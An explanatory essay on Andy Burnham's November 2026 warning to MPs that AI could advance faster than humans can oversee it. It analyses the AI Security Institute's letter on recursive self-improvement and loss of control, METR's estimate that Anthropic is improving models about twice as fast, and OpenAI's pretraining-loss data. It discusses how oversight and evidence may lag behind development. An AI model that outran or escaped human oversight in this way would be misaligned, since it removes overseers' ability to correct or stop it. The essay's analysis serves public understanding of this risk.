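# Andy Burnham's November 2026 warning on AI and human control

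## The hearing of 30 November 2026 and its background

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, told a committee of MPs that artificial intelligence could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was relaying a judgement from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, which had written to him the day before. He read two passages of the letter aloud and proposed four principles for an international agreement. According to the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he described the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI".

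Burnham was answering Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the Business Committee). Byrne said that AI was giving criminals and hostile states new tools, and that the past month's debate had been about companies "beginning to use AI to improve AI, without humans in the loop". He asked how Burnham would strengthen the country's defences against AI-enabled attacks, and how he was thinking about systems that advance faster than anyone can make them safe.

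Burnham had prepared his answer before the hearing. Two questions earlier, while discussing a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), he had told the chair that he had "something significant to say about AI" and wondered aloud whether to say it then or later. He also said that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. Byrne's question therefore determined when he gave the warning, but probably little else about it. Most of his reply dealt with international agreement. He had already told the chair about a review of domestic defences covering every government department.

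### The committee, the institute and the terms

The Liaison Committee consists of the MPs who chair the House of Commons select committees, the cross-party groups that each follow a government department or a subject. Beyond the Vote's *Liaison Committee (Commons)* lists 30 members and notes that they question the Prime Minister about policy, usually three times a year. The committee cannot pass a law or bind the government, but its members know their subjects and can question a Prime Minister on the record for an afternoon. Fifteen members attended on 30 November, under Dame Meg Hillier, for Burnham's first appearance. He told them that "it felt right" to begin there, given the weight of what he had to say.

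His subject was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write a program, summarise a contract and work through a chemistry problem, unlike software that does one job, such as reading X-rays. There is no fixed threshold for "frontier", so a model that qualifies one year may not the next. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

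Byrne and Burnham were both worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one, which builds a more capable one in turn, without human involvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the day of the hearing, distinguishes this from the automation of AI research and development, which is already under way. AI companies now hand a growing share of their research to AI agents, which write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing. Recursive self-improvement is the end point of this automation, when people no longer do those tasks either. The process may be self-reinforcing, because better AI does more research and more research produces better AI, but the institute also sees reasons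 why progress could slow.

Judging by the institute's account, Byrne's question slightly overstated how far AI development had gone. Companies were certainly using AI to improve AI, but the institute described a process that still involved people.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Recursive self-improvement does not necessarily lead to it, since a company might automate all of its research and still be able to switch off the result. Operators might also lose control of a model built entirely by people. The two are linked because people need time to measure what a new model can do, assess the risks and test the safeguards. The institute's concern in the primer is that faster development could leave too little time for that work.

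The institute was founded in 2023, when Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, was Prime Minister. It tests frontier models and researches their risks. The government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, though many people still use the old one. It is well funded for such a body. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British figure. Burnham, a Labour Prime Minister, credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset".

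### From July to November

Few people would have predicted in the summer that Burnham would give this speech. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not regard AI as a priority in itself. Burnham became Prime Minister in the week of 20 July, promising major reform, as Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that week.

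Burnham reorganised the government's work on AI at once. *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Verdantix, reports that on 20 July he made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister of Cabinet rank and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had included AISI, the country's main body for testing dangerous AI. Four days later he appointed Lord Vallance, a former science minister, to chair a new AI Taskforce, which also took over responsibility for AISI. The purpose was mainly economic. The government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, gave the Taskforce the job of transforming public services and unlocking growth, with the Vaccines Taskforce as one of its models. For its first months under Burnham, AISI therefore answered to a unit whose stated aim was to increase the use of AI.

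The political setting changed in September. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused the industry of unsafe practices and of underestimating what AI could do. News of his resignation spread further than that of earlier ones like it, partly because a senior colleague agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, described a surge of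 public attention over the following days, which the heads of frontier AI companies added to by calling for a slowdown themselves.

The matter reached the House of Commons within a day. Hubinger had put the chance that AI could threaten human survival within ten years at more than 10%, and the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about that report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham replied that Davey was "absolutely right" that AI posed risks to national security, but that it could also be a source of solutions. He pointed to Narayan's seat at the Cabinet table as a sign that the government was taking the subject more seriously. His answer was much milder than the one he gave in November.

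In the same month, as he reminded the Liaison Committee, Burnham promised to put AI "at the very top" of the agenda for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain leads in 2027. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a session on 13 October at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond. Byrne's committee published a report on AI safety in the middle of November, so he had been pressing the subject for weeks when he questioned Burnham.

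Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how fast AI had grown as an issue since July, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

### The course of the day

The preparations took up the weekend. On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sir Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do, according to the Prime Minister's Office's press release that Monday, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was due to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI later. On Sunday the letter from AISI arrived, signed by the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell.

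The hearing opened on Monday afternoon with questions about the DWP attack, which had forced services offline the previous week. Hillier asked for an update and for advice to claimants. Burnham then delivered the statement in his answer to Byrne. He quoted the institute's finding that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and its conclusion that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also read out the directors' caveat that they "remain highly uncertain". He mentioned a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks and listed his principles: control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. He added that the King had been convening work on the subject and would host a session at the palace.

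Byrne welcomed the principles and asked whether the companies would accept them. According to his own record of the exchange, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that he had been talking directly to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there had told the government that "intervention is needed". He said even they were becoming worried about the acceleration and the lack of guardrails. He credited the word "guardrails" to President Trump, although Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

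PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) is timed at 14:58, which suggests that Burnham had reached the subject by then. Downing Street issued its press release at 15:14 and published the four-page letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) ten minutes later. Byrne was therefore probably questioning the Prime Minister about a letter from which he had heard only two extracts. At 19:49 Downing Street published the Prime Minister's own two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

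### What he said and what his office wrote

News reports drew on both the session and the press release, and did not always distinguish between them. The phrase "dangerous tipping point", which appeared in headlines, comes from the written statement that Downing Street issued in Burnham's name. According to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, he told MPs that AI had reached a point where it could "tip into a technology that creates significant harm". Self (2026), in *Burnham*, a report for Politics.co.uk, writes that Burnham told the committee AI could soon improve itself "without human direction in ways that we can't fully understand". The same words appear in the press release, but as his office's paraphrase, outside quotation marks.

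According to the official transcript, Burnham had finished quoting the institute's letter when he said that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", a remark he introduced with "It would appear that". The Straits Times mistakenly attributed this view to the letter. The passage he had just read was more guarded, with the directors calling it "highly uncertain" how far the use of AI to build AI would go, including whether people would drop out of the process altogether. Burnham may well have had grounds for going further, since he had spent the weekend talking to people who run the laboratories.

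On the DWP attack, by contrast, the written version was more careful than the spoken one. Burnham told Hillier that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office wrote that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" that it was AI-enabled, with investigations still going on.

Downing Street's release also says that Burnham warned of "huge risks" from the rate at which frontier AI was advancing, and that he announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. His statement to Byrne contains neither the phrase "huge risks" nor any mention of the committee. He may have covered both elsewhere in the session, since Byrne's question was the third of 71. The release paraphrases the warning, so "huge risks" is safest treated as Downing Street's summary of his view. The release is the firmer source for the committee.

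In the statement itself, Burnham said that AI had "huge potential to change society for the better", giving health research as his example, and that it would bring "huge societal gains" within the next decade. He told the MPs that he was not speaking "to alarm anybody, or to create a sense that all is doom", and that the right starting point was how to get the most from AI for humankind. The Prime Minister's Office kept some of this in its release, opening his written quotation with a line about healthcare, jobs and growth, but it left out the disclaimer. He would therefore have seemed more alarmed to someone who read only the release than he did when he answered Byrne.

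## The AI Security Institute's letter to the Prime Minister

Burnham's spoken warning and Downing Street's written one both drew on the letter from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors at the AI Security Institute. Burnham read three of its sentences to the MPs, and Self and The Straits Times quoted two more. Those five sentences contain most of an argument, in more cautious wording than Burnham or his office later used.

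### The signatories

Self called de Zoete the institute's director and Burnikell its director of research, while the AI Security Institute introduced both as "AISI's Directors" on its web page for the letter. The descriptions are compatible, and de Zoete appears to be in overall charge. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, addressed him as "Director" when it wrote on 7 September to ask for a meeting with the institute.

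That request was also a complaint, as the MPs had first asked for a meeting in July and had waited almost two months for confirmation. By the end of November, the institute was publishing its directors' view of the risks at Burnham's request. The directors may have expected a wide readership from the start, since they defined recursive self-improvement.

De Zoete and Burnikell were officials advising their own head of government. They had good grounds for a view because their staff test models before the public sees them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. The institute has some interest in other people taking AI's dangers seriously, since it tests for them. But it also answered to a taskforce whose job was to spread the use of AI, so it is hard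 to say which way its position would have biased its judgement.

### The argument

Put in order, the directors' reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AI capabilities are advancing rapidly.
2. AI companies now use AI to build their next models.
3. There is evidence that this speeds up development.
4. It is highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.
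5. Current safety techniques have significant limitations.
6. There is no reliable evidence that those techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.
7. So, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm.

The "so" is an interpretation, though Burnham supports it. He introduced the last of these claims to the MPs as the directors' conclusion. Self wrote "They concluded" before a different sentence, about how late governments might get clear evidence, perhaps only because that sentence comes near the end of the letter. The argument above does not depend on when that evidence arrives.

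AI companies report that they already use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Its staff wrote all their own code until 2023, then pasted in short snippets from chatbots, then let coding agents write and edit entire files. Agents now also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives the date of the last stage, in which agents build and train models on their own, as "20XX?".

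Showing that AI's help speeds up AI development is harder. AI can also improve faster because companies buy more computing power or hire more people, and an observer has to separate those causes from AI's own contribution. The directors wrote only that there was "evidence" of the effect, and they did not say how large it was in the sentence that Burnham read out. Their claim is best read as a fairly modest inference from observations.

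The directors did not forecast how far the process will go, and there are reasonable arguments on the sceptical side. Der Spiegel (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, who had just completed a doctorate at Stanford on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. Yang said that the process still depended on people. They still chose which part of the code the AI should work on, whereas a system that really improved itself would need only one broad instruction, which it would break down into smaller tasks. He added that AI was not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. He was speaking in June, which is a long time ago in this field, and neither obstacle looks permanent. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* identifies a shortage of data as another possible obstacle, which could hold back the cycle even if AI could do the programming.

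The institute can observe the limitations of current safety techniques by testing models and their safeguards. The current lack of reliable evidence concerns much more capable systems, which do not exist yet. Researchers cannot test those systems, so they have to extrapolate from current models, and the directors judged that this could not yet support a promise that the techniques would work. They did not write that the techniques would fail, only that no one has good grounds for relying on them to work.

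The conclusion follows from these premises only if oversight speeds up less than development. Companies use AI in safety work too, as Byrne noted when he asked Burnham about Anthropic. If AI helped safety researchers as much as it helped the people who build models, capabilities might advance very quickly without getting further ahead of oversight. The institute's primer offers part of an answer, since measuring and testing a model take people time. Yang's remark about evaluation also suggests that oversight would lag, because an AI system that writes good code but judges results poorly will help developers more than it helps the people checking their work. It is plausible that AI will speed up oversight less than development, but the conclusion depends on that assumption.

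The directors' conclusion does not depend on recursive self-improvement. Development could become too fast to oversee even while people still set the goals and chose the experiments, if AI did enough of the rest. Believing that full self-improvement is decades away, or impossible, is therefore not enough to refute the conclusion. Downing Street's release makes this easy to miss because it ties the danger to systems that "could build themselves without human control".

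### How strong the conclusion is

The directors qualified their conclusion in several ways. They presented it as a judgement ("we believe") and limited it to "the current course", so it would not apply if companies or governments changed what they were doing. They wrote that capabilities "could" outrun control, with "potentially" significant consequences, and that they "remain highly uncertain".

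The directors probably meant something stronger than a strict reading of that last phrase, which would make their claim very weak. Saying that something could happen only means it is possible, and being highly uncertain of that means doubting even the possibility. Two officials would hardly need to write to a Prime Minister about a bare possibility. More likely, they saw a serious chance of losing oversight and could not say how large it was. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had been willing to put a number, more than 10%, on a much worse outcome. The directors gave no number, and someone could honestly have written their sentence whether they thought the chance was one in twenty or one in two.

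The directors' claim is also hard to disprove. If the companies kept firm control of their systems for the next ten years, the directors could fairly reply that they had only written "could". This would be a serious fault in a scientific prediction, but it matters less in advice to a government, which routinely prepares for things that will probably not happen. A 1% chance of flooding in any given year is reason enough to build a wall if the town behind it is large. But because the sentence gives no probability, a minister could not use it to decide how much growth to give up, or how long to delay a useful medical system, in return for more safety.

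Byrne and his colleagues were less careful in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published eleven days before the date of the letter. They wrote, in the present tense and without a hedge, that frontier models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". The two statements are not quite about the same thing, since managing risks includes passing laws and setting up institutions, while the directors wrote about overseeing and controlling the systems themselves. Britain could already be behind on managing the risks without yet being behind on controlling the systems.

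The Prime Minister's Office was careful in one part of its release and careless in another. Its summary of Burnham's conversations with the institute and the heads of the laboratories said that "it looks like we could be approaching" a point at which people had little or no part in AI development, which is close to the directors' tone. A few paragraphs later, in a quotation issued in Burnham's name, it wrote without qualification that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

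Reuters credited the letter with a stronger claim, that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but those words were Burnham's. In the Liaison Committee's official transcript, the quotation from the letter ends after the definition of recursive self-improvement. Burnham then remarks that this is what Byrne was "pointing towards", and afterwards says that the prospect appears to have come closer. Byrne's own record of the exchange also leaves this remark outside the quoted passages. Burnham had interrupted his reading to comment, and a reporter listening to him could not have heard where the quotation ended.

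The mistake is understandable, but it changes what the institute appears to have told the government. If its directors had written that self-improvement had come a lot closer, they would have been claiming to know roughly where the industry stood and how fast it was moving. But they thought clear evidence that companies were approaching self-improvement might not arrive in time. It would be odd to write that while also confidently reporting that companies were approaching it.

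### Why clear evidence may come late

In his answer to Byrne, Burnham did not read out the sentence with the most awkward consequences for a government. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI progress "could now move extremely quickly", and that "clear evidence of a sharp acceleration" might become available only "once it is already under way". They said the same of signs that companies were close to recursive self-improvement or had reached it.

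The directors thought there was already some evidence of some acceleration, but they expected *clear* evidence of a *sharp* acceleration to come late, so the two claims are consistent. The second is a forecast, like the conclusion about oversight, and they hedged it with "may". But there are fairly ordinary reasons to think it is right.

One is that a change in a trend is difficult to see while it is happening. In May the newsletter writer Todd concluded, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that it was too early to tell. The best evidence for an acceleration was Mythos, an Anthropic model with striking hacking abilities, which seemed to be ahead of the earlier trend, particularly on tasks that an AI agent carries out by itself. But Mythos was a single data point, and Anthropic might have built it with an unusually large increase in computing power that it could not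 repeat, in which case the next model would fall back towards the earlier trend. Revenue from frontier AI also seemed to be accelerating, but Todd thought that this might fade too once Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but it was not obvious that this was enough to matter.

Todd was being sensible. Anyone in his position would have had to wait for the next model, and probably the one after that. In an ordinary industry the wait would do little harm. But if AI is helping to build each model, the developers may be getting faster while outsiders collect more data. The developers will have built several more models by the time the trend is beyond dispute.

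Outsiders also learn things later than the companies do. A laboratory knows how much of its research AI is doing, and it can study a new model for weeks or months before anyone else hears of it. The British government cannot require companies to disclose either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute cannot legally make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. The Financial Times report about Anthropic's latest model, which AJ Bell relayed in September, suggested that this goodwill had limits. If a laboratory crossed an important threshold internally, de Zoete and Burnikell might find out only when the company chose to tell them.

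Companies do sometimes give notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, an early November issue of his weekly newsletter, quoted Anthropic's amended filing for its sale of shares to the public, which said that the company "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This counts somewhat against the directors, because a frontier company gave a public warning before the event, more than three weeks before they wrote to Burnham. But it was not clear evidence, because a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to list every risk it can think of, and "may imminently" is vague. The warning was also written for investors, and a government that depended on such filings would be relying on a company's decision to go public, which happens only once.

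Even a prompt warning helps only if the interval between the first clear sign and the harm is longer than the time a government needs to respond. The directors worried that the interval might be short. Governments usually take a long time to respond, since ministers have to agree on a policy, draft a law and get it through Parliament, and an international agreement takes even longer. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was already worried about this in the spring. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Leung said that what kept her up at night was "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments". According to The Straits Times, Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait to act until the G20 leaders met in November 2027, almost a year after the letter.

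This was a problem for the government's existing approach. In a reply on 23 September to a letter from Byrne about regulation, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote that ministers would continue "to examine carefully" how institutions and rules needed to respond "as the technology develops", and that they were keeping every possible intervention under consideration. Although he did not say that the government was waiting for proof, a policy of responding as the technology develops assumes that the government will see the development in time, and de Zoete and Burnikell had now told the Prime Minister that it might not.

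If the directors are right, a lack of evidence for a sharp acceleration is less reassuring. Suppose that a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that one has begun, looks for clear signs of it and finds none. If a real acceleration would have had a 90% chance of producing clear signs by now, the minister's estimate should fall to about 2%. If that chance were only 30%, as the directors' claim might imply, the estimate should fall only to about 15%.[^1] These numbers are invented, but with any others it would still be true that the later the evidence tends to arrive, the less a minister can conclude from not finding it.

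[^1]: This uses Bayes' rule and assumes that clear signs never appear without a real acceleration: 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02, and 0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15.

The same reasoning shows the limits of the directors' claim. In both cases, the chance stayed at or below the minister's starting figure of 20%. Clear evidence would probably come late, but that is no reason to believe that an acceleration has begun, and it would be a mistake to treat every quiet month as a sign of hidden progress. The starting figure has to be based on something else, such as the evidence that AI is already speeding up development.

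It also doesn't follow that a government should act at once on everything it fears. Early rules have drawbacks, and rules written before anyone understands the danger may target the wrong thing. The directors' uncertainty is a reason for care, since the acceleration might stall for lack of data or because AI remains poor at judging its own work. But some measures are useful whether or not it stalls. A government could decide in advance what it would do if certain partial signs appeared, rather than start the discussion once they did. It could also try to get information sooner, by seeing models before release and hearing about incidents quickly. Neither step requires ministers to believe that recursive self-improvement is close, only to accept that they might be among the last to know about it.

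### Recommendations

The five sentences contain no recommendations. The directors implied that a different course might be safer when they wrote "on the current course", and they may have described one elsewhere in the four pages.

Burnham's office announced several measures involving the institute on 30 November. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation of their models, and made its expertise available to other countries. His office did not attribute any of these measures to de Zoete and Burnikell's letter, which it described only as having briefed him on the growing risks.

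The four principles have several possible sources. Burnham told Byrne that his intervention had come from conversations with the laboratories and other leaders, as well as from the institute. Byrne wrote that his committee's report had already set out many of the principles.

The closest thing to a recommendation that Burnham passed on to the MPs was about timing. He said that "all the advice I have been given" was that "the decisive decisions" would have to come in this period, but he did not say who had given it. Anyone who shared the directors' view of how late the evidence might arrive would have had good reason to give that advice.

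## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI development

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there was evidence of AI speeding up AI development. The sentence Burnham read out named no study, and they may have meant the institute's own tests. But outsiders could check the claim against two sets of figures published in the weeks before they wrote. An independent evaluator published the results of eleven weeks at Anthropic, and OpenAI released a measurement that laboratories usually keep private. Both suggest that models are improving faster than before, but neither shows how much of the change is due to AI.

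### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It relies on the goodwill of the companies it studies. METR says on its website that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have given it free access to their models. It also lists the AI Security Institute as a partner, but this does not show that the directors had METR's figures in mind.

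The fullest public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR took no payment from Anthropic for it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews.

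The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR alone decided its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and remove non-public information from the published text.

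METR based the public part of its estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, so models from different years can go on the same graph. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees first had access. It then compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025.

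They have risen about 1.9 times as fast since then, so Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong (dprkay, 2026). That implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the error in each model's score. A larger problem is that the index has no natural unit, so treating a rise from 140 to 150 as equal to a rise from 150 to 160 requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

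Adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said the main analysis may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another possible explanation it gave is that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

After also weighing evidence they could not publish, most of the team still concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They added that 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them, and they limited the estimate to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the problem clearly and grade the result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, left that limit out of its summary, so a reader could easily have thought that everything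 Anthropic's models do was improving twice as fast.

### What the 80% applies to

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a much smaller claim than that AI does 80% of the work or accounts for 80% of the progress.

If Anthropic's old pace was 1 unit of progress a year and its new pace is 2, the acceleration is 1 unit. On METR's figures, AI's additional help accounts for 80% of that, or 0.8 units, which is 40% of the company's current yearly progress. Without that help, Anthropic would make 1.2 units a year, still a fifth more than before. If the different causes multiply each other instead of adding up, it would make about 1.15 units, which is only slightly lower.

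The answer depends more on the speed-up itself. If the true pace were 1.3, 80% of the acceleration would be 0.24 units, or 18% of Anthropic's progress. If the pace were 3, it would be 1.6 units, or just over half.

The 80% figure is also for October 2026, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, so AI probably contributed less than 80% of the extra year of progress that Anthropic gained over the whole twelve months. The earlier pace also included some help from AI, because Anthropic's staff were already using chatbots and early coding agents in the comparison period.

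METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build a model) did not explain the acceleration, but the 80% figure was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

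In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that when staff report a speedup of this size, a company moving only twice as fast is roughly what to expect. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI models improve through more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Developing better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range at this stage of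 the argument is four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

Cotra was surprised by how well this matched the polls. The match is weak evidence, because squaring a number also magnifies any error in it, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a review that May of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, used a different method and got a lower minimum. Starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had made them more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with that too.

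### Other explanations for Anthropic's figures

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist (2024) makes the best sceptical argument, accepting METR's graph but disputing the cause. The argument appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and later covered METR's report. The leading score on the Epoch index had already started rising faster once before, in 2024. Epoch AI measured that acceleration at 90% and noted that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Nobody credited coding agents with it, since they were not good enough at the time.

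According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If the second doubling had a new cause, the industry's leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

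This would help to explain why METR's figure fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. It is also consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has kept the pace up since. Anthropic had shown METR internal data on both stages of training and the computing power each had used, so METR's staff were better placed than anyone else outside Anthropic to tell a change in training methods from help by AI. However, Anthropic removed their reasons from the published version.

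A second objection is that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support this view, but argues that the internal models in METR's graph refute it. He seems right that a jump alone doesn't fit the data. But when dprkay redrew the graph, a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fit quite well. In that case, AI's effect could be real but much smaller than METR's central estimate.

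The two explanations should become easier to tell apart over time. The pace should keep rising as models improve if better models are speeding up research, but settle at its new level if Anthropic switched to a better kind of training. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9 with the newer internal models, which slightly favours AI as the cause. But the difference is well within METR's margin of error.

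### The redactions and the share sale

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions and mark where a conclusion depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

The reason for the redactions is plausible, and even public-spirited if one worries about a race, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors. The scores behind the 1.9 figure are available to examine, but the case for attributing most of the acceleration to AI is largely hidden, so the public has to take this most important step on trust. Full publication would not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and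 that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to appear to be making rapid progress. Tom's Hardware noted that the company had published an earlier set of figures on AI-written code days after filing to go public, and that those figures were self-reported and unaudited. Investors would presumably pay more for a company whose product helps build the next one.

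METR's estimate can be defended against this objection. METR was unpaid and controlled its own conclusions, and it had criticised Anthropic before, finding in its May review that the company's risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic's own public claim was also lower than METR's. In August, according to Brinsa, it reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of the same report. Anthropic may have had a reason to stay below 2, since its safety policy, as Cotra describes it, treats a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI as "dramatic acceleration". Because the company also had this incentive to report a smaller speedup, its motive to impress investors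 is a weaker objection than it first appears, and the redactions are a stronger one.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures do not depend on benchmarks. Companies train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing and code. Then, during reinforcement learning, the company rewards good answers to train the model to do useful things such as solving science problems.

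Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage of training went. Researchers test the model on text it has not seen and check what probability it gave to each piece that came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a perfect predictor would score 0. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would score 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of equally likely options, so this model's perplexity would be 2.

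In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration is striking because each further reduction in loss normally takes much more computing power than the last.

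Assuming the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the perplexity of OpenAI's models used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. This doesn't mean the models are becoming useful seven times as fast, because nobody knows how to convert perplexity into research done or diseases cured. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss also leaves out everything a model learns in the second stage. He published his own company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

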